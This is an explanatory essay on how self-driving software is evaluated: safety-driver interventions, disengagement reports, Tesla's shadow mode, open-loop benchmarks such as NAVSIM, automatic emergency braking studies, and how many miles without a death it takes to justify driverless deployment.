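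Asking the driver helps, but her answer is a quick judgement. In Uber's cars, a tablet showed two buttons for ten seconds after the driver took over. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for the rest, usually cases where the car had behaved oddly. The driver had to choose without knowing what the car would have done next.

Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when an assisted car approaches the one in front faster than a person would. They fitted a simple model to the way people braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from the same starting point as the assisted car. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for each 0.01 per second by which the assisted car's closing rate (the inverse of time to collision) exceeded the simulated human's. But adding this measure barely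 improved predictions of when takeovers would happen, raising the score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This suggests that some drivers take over because the car brakes later than they would, though it might still have braked in time. Other interventions come when little time is left. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on one in front. In 40% of them, the time to collision after the takeover was less than two seconds. Counting needless takeovers as faults makes the software look worse than it is. If a driver takes over late and avoids a crash by luck, the supervision seems more effective than it is.

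### Replaying what would have happened

A developer can replay an intervention in simulation to find out whether it was necessary. The replay starts from the recorded scene just before the takeover, leaves out the human's action and lets the software keep driving. If the simulated car crashes, the developer counts the intervention as necessary. The result depends on what the other road users do in the simulation, because the recording shows only how they behaved after the human took over.

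Suppose a car starts an unprotected left turn with an oncoming vehicle 45 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second. The safety driver brakes immediately. In the replay, the car instead keeps accelerating at 3 metres per second squared and needs about 3.2 seconds to clear the lane. If the oncoming vehicle holds its speed, it arrives after three seconds and the two collide, so the intervention was necessary. If its driver reacts after one second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle is still more than four metres away when the turning car clears the lane, so the intervention was arguably unnecessary.

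Uncertainty about other drivers matters even when they don't react to the car. Wang and Zhou used their braking model to predict the gap to the car in front over the five seconds after a takeover. The typical error was 1.34 metres when they gave the model the recorded motion of that car, and 1.84 metres when the model had to extrapolate the motion from what was known at the takeover. This was for two cars in the same lane, a much easier case than a junction where each driver responds to the other.

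The recorded signals can also misrepresent what was on the road at the time. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the car in front was clearly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the signals. A replay based only on those signals might leave out the hazard that made the driver intervene.

Volvo had to assume how the pedestrian would move when it simulated the Tempe crash with its emergency braking switched on. It ran 20 versions, varying her speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its path. Volvo assumed in every version that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed, and that the sensors worked perfectly. The result could have been different if she had stopped in front of the car.

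The NTSB had other evidence that Volvo's braking would have helped, including a physical test in which the same model of car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it. Uber also reran the crash with its software from September 2018, using the pedestrian's known positions, and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This replay is more convincing than one of a near miss at a junction, because with that much warning, the outcome depends less on how the pedestrian would have reacted.

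### Are California's disengagement reports a useful measure?

Under rules from 2014, California required companies testing cars with safety drivers to report their automated mileage and disengagements each year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. People have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The score is ambiguous in the same way as individual interventions, because a company has to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. For example, counting only the 6,206 takeovers that Wang and Zhou kept after filtering, instead of all 16,446, would make the average distance between takeovers 2.65 times as long, with no change in the driving. A company can also raise its score by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

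Inattentive drivers also raise the average distance between disengagements, just as a tired operator can lower a robot's intervention rate. The log of the drive that ended in the Tempe crash is an example, though the crash was outside California. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took over three seconds later. She didn't take over again until 0.02 seconds before the impact, so the minutes she spent looking at her phone would count as driving without a disengagement.

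The reports are more useful for tracking one company over time, if it keeps the same routes, drivers and counting rules. They are a poor way to compare companies, and they can't show how often a car would crash without its safety driver.

### Tesla's crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a human monitor in each car. It began offering a few rides without monitors in January 2026, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counts 14 crashes, two of which caused minor injuries. Nearly all of them happened before the rides without monitors began. The count comes from reports that Tesla must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

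Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, estimated one crash every 55,000 miles, based on the first nine crashes and roughly 500,000 miles driven between July and November 2025. With only nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000. The mileage is also uncertain, as *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, which SoylentNews reposted from another outlet, gives about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November. That would mean one crash every 78,000 miles.

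Jacobs compares Tesla's rate with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Tesla's rate looks worse than both, but the rates are not directly comparable. The later crashes listed by SoylentNews include two in which a car reversed into an object at 1 or 2 mph and one in which a bus and a stationary Tesla collided, and human drivers may never report bumps like these.

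The crash reports also don't include the crashes that the monitors prevented, so the software alone might have done considerably worse. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's newer driverless service, but the vehicle and service are also different, so this count doesn't isolate the effect of removing the monitors.

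For months, Tesla had its crash descriptions redacted as confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the software had failed or a human had intervened too late. Descriptions released later showed that a human was driving the car remotely in at least two cases. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which a safety monitor asked for help and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel.

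## What can be learned from a system that only watches or advises?

A developer can run a system that only watches over millions of miles, without endangering anyone, and learn what it fails to detect and when it would brake for no reason. The developer still won't know what would have happened if the system had been driving. A system that gives advice does influence events, but only through a human, whose reactions then affect everything the developer measures.

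### The shadow-mode loop

A safety driver has to catch a car's mistakes before they cause harm, but in shadow mode nobody has to. The developer installs new software, the candidate, in a car that a human is driving, and then works in a loop:

1. The candidate receives the live sensor data and computes what it sees or what it would do.
2. The car records this output without acting on it.
3. Software in the car compares the output with a reference, such as the human's actions, another sensor or an older version of the software.
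4. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, the car saves a few seconds of data and uploads them.
5. People, or networks too large to run in a car, label the recording with the right answer.
6. The developer retrains the candidate on the larger dataset and sends the new version to the cars.

The fourth step keeps uploads small enough for the loop to be practical. A car that detects one disagreement an hour and uploads ten seconds of footage each time sends about 0.3% of what its cameras record.

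Tesla has relied on this method more publicly than any other carmaker. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018, the company said it had no disengagements to report for the previous year because it had not driven any cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. Instead, it had hundreds of thousands of customers' cars in which features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla claimed to use data from billions of miles of driving. That figure covers the whole fleet, so it isn't the distance over which any one feature was tested.

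Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*, which covered a Tesla event for investors in 2019, reported that the software computed what the car would have done with Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system) switched on and compared this with what the driver did. At the time, 425,000 Teslas were supplying data. Axios noted that nobody outside the company could tell whether these data were better for training than the smaller amounts that other developers collected more deliberately. Tesla did not claim that watching was enough, and a later letter to the regulator, quoted by Electrek, also lists simulation, test tracks and hazard analysis.

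### Karpathy's 221 triggers

In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company had used shadow mode to build a network that detects other vehicles from camera images. His team wrote 221 triggers, which are rules for when a car should save a recording. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that developing them took four months. Some were for disagreements between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others were for scenes likely to cause trouble, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on the roof.

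Many of the triggers had nothing to do with the driver. One of Tesla's fired when the box that the software draws around a detected object shook too much from one image to the next. Real cars don't jump about, so this trigger could catch an error without comparing the software's output to a reference. Su Qingtao, writing for the Chinese outlet 42HOW, points out that companies copying Tesla often overlooked such triggers and treated shadow mode purely as a comparison between the software's decisions and the driver's.

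Tesla went through the loop seven times. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, one step was to turn wrong predictions into tests that every later version had to pass. The final dataset contained one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for training, says the cameras recorded 36 images a second.

One million ten-second clips make about 2,800 hours, only about twice the 60 days of driving behind ChauffeurNet. At 30 mph, they would cover about 83,000 miles. Tesla's advantage therefore came more from the number of miles it could search for unusual moments than from the amount of data it trained on. All of these numbers come from the company, and they measure the size of the effort, not how much safer the cars became.

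### What does a silent system measure well?

Shadow mode works best for perception, because whether there is a lorry ahead doesn't depend on who is driving. The people who label a recording can also use hindsight. A dark shape 100 metres away may be impossible to identify, but a few seconds later it fills the image, and the labeller can go back and correct the earlier frames.

Errors of this kind can also help predict how well a car drives. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving (2023)* tested the same driving software in a simulator with each of 16 object detectors. The detectors' scores on recorded data correlated highly with how well the simulated car drove, so they can be used for rough comparisons between detectors. Because only the detector changed, predicting the car's performance was much easier than predicting how a whole new driving policy would behave.

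Shadow mode can also find false alarms, because the recording contains the outcome of what the human did. If new emergency-braking software would have braked hard on an open motorway, and the human drove on without incident, the braking would almost certainly have been unnecessary. If the software makes this mistake once every million miles, a fleet driving ten million miles a day will expose it about ten times a day. The recording is much less useful when the human brakes and the software would not have, because it doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without braking, or whether the software would have braked half a second later.

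Large fleets encounter rare scenes for the same reason that they produce false alarms. Because the candidate runs on the car's own computer, in real heat and vibration, shadow mode also exposes computing faults, such as answers that arrive too late to be useful. But the candidate must not slow down the software that the car depends on. Su reports that many Chinese cars relied on a chip whose supplier did not let carmakers use it for their own shadow software. Carmakers would have needed a second chip in every car, which was too expensive for a whole fleet.

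Comparing the software with the driver causes further problems:

- The driver may be wrong, or may simply have a different style. One engineer whom Su quotes suggests assuming that the driver is at fault when the disagreement is large and the software when it is small. That would discard the software's worst mistakes.
- The comparison doesn't show which part of the software failed. If the candidate would have braked for no reason, it may have seen an obstacle that wasn't there, or correctly seen a car and wrongly predicted that it would cut in. Engineers have to trace this by hand.
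- Some faults produce no disagreement. If the software loses sight of a cyclist for a moment and a later stage fills in the gap, its decision still matches the driver's, and the car uploads nothing.

### The consequences of actions not taken

A shadow-mode recording shows only the consequences of what the human did. In the notation used for world models, it contains samples of p(x′ | x, a) only where a is the action the human took.

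Suppose a planner has a slight bias that carries the car 0.1 metres to the left every second. In every logged frame, the planner starts from where the human has put the car, so its plan for the next second is only 0.1 metres off, which is well within the differences between good drivers. If the planner were in control, each second would start where the last one ended, and after ten seconds without correction the car would be a metre off course. That would take it out of its lane, because a car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

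Another planner might have the same bias but steer back whenever it detected that the car was off centre, which would make it safe to use. The two planners look identical on recordings of a human who stays in the middle of the lane, because the recorded car is never off centre. The first planner's drift grows in the same way as the copying errors in behaviour cloning.

Decisions such as whether to wait or go have a similar problem. Suppose the candidate agrees with the human on 99% of decisions, a drive has 500 of them, and each is independent of the others. The chance that the two agree throughout a drive is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On average, the first disagreement comes at the hundredth decision, and the rest of the recording is of a drive the candidate would not have had. In reality, many disagreements would be harmless. They also cluster at difficult junctions, so more than 0.7% of drives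 would match from start to finish, but these would mostly be the easy ones.

The 0.7% also limits a statistical remedy called *off-policy evaluation*, which takes the cases in which the human happened to do what the candidate would have done and gives them extra weight to stand in for the rest. This can work for a single decision if people vary enough. Some drivers accept a four-second gap and others don't, so the recordings contain both outcomes, although the drivers who accept it may also be more skilful. For a whole drive of 500 decisions, very little usable data is left. And if no human ever pulled out into a two-second gap, weighting can't show what would have happened. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that such estimates vary too widely to be of much use in complex settings.

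The alternative is to predict the missing consequences with a simulator, which may itself be learned from recordings.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

If candidates that matched the human more closely also drove better, developers could live without the missing consequences. Researchers have tested this by scoring many policies on recordings and then letting the same policies drive in a simulator. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 if the two scores are unrelated and 1 if one rises in exact proportion to the other. (For error measures, where lower is better, the figures here leave out the minus sign.)

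Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images. They measured each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then how often it reached its destination in a simulated town not used in training. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in how often the networks reached their destinations.

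Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A mistake like that lasts a second or two and hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Recording more camera views improved the correlation more than changing the error formula did. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, the correlation rose to 0.77. The extra views make it possible to test what the network would do when the car isn't pointing where the expert pointed it, which is also why NVIDIA used side cameras in training. With the front camera alone, the best formula reached 0.65. It ignored small errors and counted only whether the network chose left, right or straight on. Adding up errors over several steps should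 catch a steady drift, but it did not improve the correlation.

Even the better formulas did poorly on a harder test. Aich and colleagues ran 82 policies through longer simulated routes and used a score that also penalises collisions and other violations. The left-right-straight formula's correlation with this score fell to 0.22, while another formula, which Codevilla and colleagues had recommended, reached 0.56. Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in situations where the network is uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same image with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs differ. Weighting the errors this way raised the correlation to 0.69. They also tried the method on small real vehicles, one of which drove among pedestrians on a walkway. On these longer drives, a plain average of the errors correlated better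 with the overall driving score.

### A good score without looking at the road

On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives that many researchers used to compare driving systems, a network could get a top score without any data about its surroundings. An earlier network, AD-MLP, had done this using the car's own motion, including the path it had just driven. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, argued that the past path could reveal the answer because a human driver had produced it. They removed it, leaving only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left".

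Over the next three seconds, this blind network's planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the one the human drove. For UniAD, a much more elaborate system, the average was 0.46 metres with cameras and the car's motion together, and 1.03 metres with cameras alone. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed was closer to the human's path than UniAD with cameras alone, at 0.83 metres.

This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. The car's motion also reveals what the human driver has already decided, just as the dashboard light revealed that the driver was braking. Li and colleagues found that VAD, another camera-based system, had learned to rely on the car's motion. Its planned paths were hardly any worse when they replaced all its images with blank ones, but became absurd when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

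The blind network also did as well as UniAD on the standard collision measure, so Li and colleagues had to add one that counts how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. The blind network's paths crossed it in 2.9% of cases and UniAD's in 1.6%. A developer who compares a shadow system with the human driver can overrate the system in the same way, because it also knows the speed the human has chosen.

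### NAVSIM and its successor

*NAVSIM (2024)*, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving, tries to fix both the easy scenes and the scoring. It leaves out scenes in which a car could do well by holding its speed and direction. This filtering lowered the score for that rule from 79% to 22%, while the human's score rose from 91% to 95%.

*NAVSIM* also stops asking how close a plan is to the human's. It moves a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds and scores the result:

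score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road. TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, EP measures its progress along the route, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 83%. The same plan scores 0 if the car hits a pedestrian. A blind network like the one Li and colleagues used gets 65.6%, while systems with cameras get about 84%.

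In the first version of *NAVSIM*, the policy plans only once, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2026)* therefore classes it as an open-loop test. For example, if an oncoming driver in the recording kept going because the human waited to turn left, that driver will also keep going if the policy pulls out.

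The second version adds a second planning stage. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and generate, in advance, images of what the car would see from other positions four seconds later. These positions are up to two metres to either side of the human driver's, and further ahead or behind. The policy plans first from the real images, then from the generated ones, and the positions nearest to where its first plan ended count most. A planner that drifts 0.1 metres a second is 0.4 metres off after four seconds, and the second stage tests whether it steers back. Simulated vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians don't.

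Cao and colleagues compared this two-stage test with a full closed-loop simulation for 83 planners. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the simulation results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, so the second stage helped modestly. The distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the simulation results. The planners received the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images, so the comparison doesn't test whether the generated images are good enough.

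A comparison of published results also favours the newer scoring. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found eight systems with results both on *NAVSIM*'s original score and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a simulator. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. With only eight systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. For the distance from the human's path, they report a correlation of 0.36 across seven systems, which could easily be chance. (The seven pairs of results that they print give only about 0.14.)

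Wang and colleagues found that a system's collision avoidance in *NAVSIM* had a correlation of only 0.45 with its closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for its progress. SafeDrive, the system with the best safety scores, came third on *NAVSIM* but fifth on Bench2Drive, and they attribute the difference to penalties for driving too slowly. Bench2Drive multiplies a car's score by 0.7 for driving too slowly and by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, so two spells of slow driving lower the score about as much as hitting a pedestrian does. An open-loop test that predicts this score well therefore does not necessarily predict safety well.

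Open-loop scores are more dependable for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as the company enlarged a single type of network, but the pattern did not carry over to other types. A developer can therefore use shadow mode to check whether a new version has become worse at something. Apart from the tests on small vehicles, though, all of these correlations are with driving in a simulator, so they don't show how well open-loop scores predict performance on the road.

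### When the driver hears the advice

In shadow mode, the driver's action a depends on the situation s but not on the software. In advisory mode, the software sends her a message m, so her behaviour changes from p(a | s) to p(a | s, m), and the recordings no longer show what she would have done by herself.

Suppose software recommends pulling out at 100 gaps in traffic, and drivers would have taken 60 of them unaided. When they see the recommendations, they take 80. Their agreement with the software rises from 60% to 80%, even though the software has not improved. If the developer then uses the recordings as demonstrations, the next version will learn partly from the current version's advice.

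Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If a driver hears an alarm, brakes, and doesn't crash, the alarm may have prevented a crash, or it may have been false and startled her into braking. The developer can find out by keeping the alarm silent in some cars, chosen at random, while still recording when it would have sounded. The silent cars are in shadow mode, and they show how often drivers crash without the warning. Advisory mode is therefore more informative than watching alone, because it can measure how the system's warnings affect drivers, though it doesn't measure how the system would drive.

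People also adjust to advice, and they can come to trust it too little or too much. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a driver gets into real danger of hitting the car in front once every 10,000 miles. The system warns her in 95% of these cases, but also sounds a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. She will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and may learn to ignore the warnings or switch the system off. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but real warnings would come later.

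The opposite danger is that she relies on the alarm and watches the road less. If she misses one hazard in 100 and the system misses one in ten, together they miss one in 1,000, provided their failures are unrelated. If she relaxes and starts to miss one in ten, together they miss one in 100, which is no better than when she drove attentively without the alarm. Safety drivers are prone to the same complacency, but here she is still steering.

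### What does the power to brake add?

Cars offer an unusually large comparison between systems that advise and systems that act. Forward-collision warning sounds an alarm when the car is closing too fast on the one in front. Automatic emergency braking detects the same danger and, if necessary, brakes by itself.

Suppose an alarm sounds when a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared uses about seven metres of the gap, so the car must start braking within 1.3 seconds. A driver who reacts in one second avoids the crash, but one who takes two seconds hits the other car before slowing down. Automatic braking helps the slower driver, and it can wait until the last moment to brake, so false alarms don't cause much unnecessary braking.

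The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership that pools data from carmakers and the US government. It compares the equipment of individual cars with police records of crashes. Fortune (2022) reported its first study, which drew on 12 million crashes. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, describes the second, which covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. An older study appears in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), from IIHS, an insurer-funded institute that later updated the figures.

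The table shows how far rear-end crashes fell compared with cars that had neither system. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Study and type of crash | Warning alone | Warning and braking | Further fall when braking is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all rear-end crashes | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| IIHS, with injuries | 20% | 56% | 45% |
| PARTS 2022, all rear-end crashes | 16% | 49% | 39% |
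| PARTS 2022, with injuries | 19% | 53% | 42% |
| PARTS 2025, all rear-end crashes | 13% | 49% | 41% |

The 13% in the last row comes from the Australian website CarExplore, not from MITRE, so it is less certain than the rest. The 49% is an average over cars from 2015 to 2023, and MITRE reports up to 52% for newer models.

In every row, warnings alone prevent some crashes and automatic braking prevents many more. No shadow log could contain these effects. Nobody can be sure that a single case of automatic braking prevented a crash, but the difference in crash rates is visible across millions of cars.

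The difference may partly reflect who buys automatic braking, as well as the system's authority to brake. People who pay extra for it may be more careful drivers, or drive on different roads, than people who don't. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, reduced this problem by comparing cars of the same model with and without the optional equipment in 22 states. This removes differences between models, but people who bought the equipment may still differ from those who bought the same model without it.

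The sensors may differ too, since a system that only warns can be cheaper and have worse sensors than one that can brake. The closest to a fair comparison is a study by Cicchino (2018) of General Motors cars, which offered either the warning alone or the warning with braking. Even there, the warning system could use a camera, radar or both, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation. Better sensing could therefore explain part of the gap in the table. It would have to explain a large part to overturn the result, because adding braking goes with a further fall of about a third or more in every study.

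That result is for rear-end crashes, where the hazard is a vehicle directly ahead. Automatic braking designed to protect pedestrians and others outside vehicles reduced frontal crashes by only 9%, according to a summary by MITRE (2025). People on foot are harder to detect than vehicles and may step into the road with little warning, so a system that can brake may still recognise the danger too late for braking to help much.

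## How much evidence justifies giving a system more authority?

Carmakers could release automatic emergency braking before measuring its effect on crashes because a human was still driving. A car with nobody ready to take over needs permission before it has that kind of crash data. Fatal crashes are so rare that no test fleet of ordinary size can show in advance that a driverless car will be involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Regulators and developers therefore extend a car's authority step by step on indirect evidence, and sometimes have to withdraw it.

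### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car is involved in deaths at a steady rate of r per mile, and one death doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). If this chance is 5%, a car with rate r or worse would rarely produce such a clean record, so the record shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

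n = −ln(0.05) / r, or about 3/r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used a nearly identical formula. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, for which the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one person dies during the driving, the equation becomes (1 + rn)e^(−rn) = 0.05, because it now includes the probability of one death as well as none. Solving it gives rn = 4.74, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human rate includes every death, whoever caused the crash, so the car's count must too.

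American roads have become slightly safer in 2026. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The half-year figure may slightly overstate the improvement, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate.

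| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, used by Kalra and Paddock | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million | 431 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 465 million |

A car twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%.

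Google had 55 test cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor Waymo has about 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, a fleet that size would cover 275 million miles in under four months. But Waymo's cars already carry passengers, so these miles come after the decision they were supposed to justify. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* puts Waymo's driverless total at roughly 220 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only put an upper limit on the death rate of about 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

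### Ways round the number

The most common way to reduce the miles needed is to count milder crashes. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher. Google's early fleet had driven only 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. An average human driver would have had about one reported injury over that distance, and these numbers are too small to show which was safer.

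To estimate deaths from the number of injuries, the developer has to assume that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for software as for human drivers. Human driving produces about 71 reported injuries for every death. Suppose a driverless car causes half as many injuries per mile, but its rare mistakes happen at high speed, so that one person dies for every 20 injured. Its death rate would be 1.93 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Software could also cause fewer deaths per injury than human drivers do, for instance if it never speeds.

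Another approach is a Bayesian calculation, which starts from how likely the developer considers each possible death rate and updates those probabilities as the miles come in. For one convenient choice of starting point, the earlier evidence counts as M₀ miles already driven without a death. After n more clean miles,

probability that the rate is no worse than r = 1 − e^(−r(M₀ + n)).

If engineers judge that their track tests, simulations and analysis are worth 200 million miles, the car needs to drive only 75 million more. With r at 1.09 per 100 million miles, that judgement implies they were already 89% sure the car was at least as safe as a human before it drove any of those 75 million. A sceptic who credits the same work with 20 million miles starts at 20% and needs another 255 million. They then disagree about the value of the earlier evidence, which may be the right thing to argue about,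 but the calculation can't settle it.

Developers can also expand in small steps, which limits the harm an unsafe car can do before anyone finds out. After 10 million miles without a death, they can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human average. At that rate, the cars would cause an average of 0.3 deaths over the next million miles, or 30 over the next 100 million. Evidence that is far too weak to justify a large expansion can therefore be enough to defend a small one.

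This works only if the next miles resemble the last and the developer notices trouble in time. Deaths are too rare to serve as the warning, so the developer has to watch milder events, which again relies on the assumption about proportions. Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. On one night in November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed stretch of freeway. Such failures violate the mileage formula's assumption that failures are independent.

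### Why do old miles lose their value?

On a system safety mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the RAND argument assumes an unchanged system used in an unchanged way (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Developers of driverless cars keep changing both the system and how it is used. If a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death, but only the last 20 million with its current software, those 20 million alone give an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles. A cautious developer would give some weight to the older miles, since most of the software carries over, but how much is again a matter of judgement.

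An update doesn't always help. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles for a software update because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, the regulator NHTSA began asking whether the update had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

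A new city or type of road weakens the evidence in a different way, because the earlier miles may include few of the situations that matter there. Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Driving a hundred million miles on dry roads would not have exposed this problem, and driving on city streets does not test what a car does when cones close a freeway lane.

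### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

On the roads where Waymo has collected data, there is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers the company's driverless miles through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks for the same places and types of road and vehicle.

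The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with a deployed airbag (76% to 98%). Its overall rates of crashes with injuries, with deployed airbags and with suspected serious injuries were all lower than the benchmarks by a statistically significant margin. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash. The study could not make a similar comparison for deaths, because average American drivers would have been involved in only about 0.6 deaths over that distance.

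Waymo has since made larger safety claims. It now cites 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

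The choice of human benchmark is open to objection because Waymo has to report its crashes, while many human drivers don't report theirs. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true human injury rate is 103 per 100 million miles, not the reported 77. Leaving unreported crashes out of the benchmark makes Waymo look worse than it is, but including them makes the comparison depend on an estimate of how many there are.

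The average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. In 2024, the American road death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles, and 30% of the deaths involved alcohol-impaired drivers. If impaired drivers account for few of the miles, the rate without those deaths would have been about 0.83. The rate for sober people driving new cars with automatic emergency braking would be lower still. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard than human drivers. The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but not for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver.

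None of these objections seems large enough to explain a 96% difference at intersections. The limits on where the evidence applies are more serious. Waymo drove the 56.7 million miles before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

### California's permit stages

California requires far fewer than 275 million miles of testing. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

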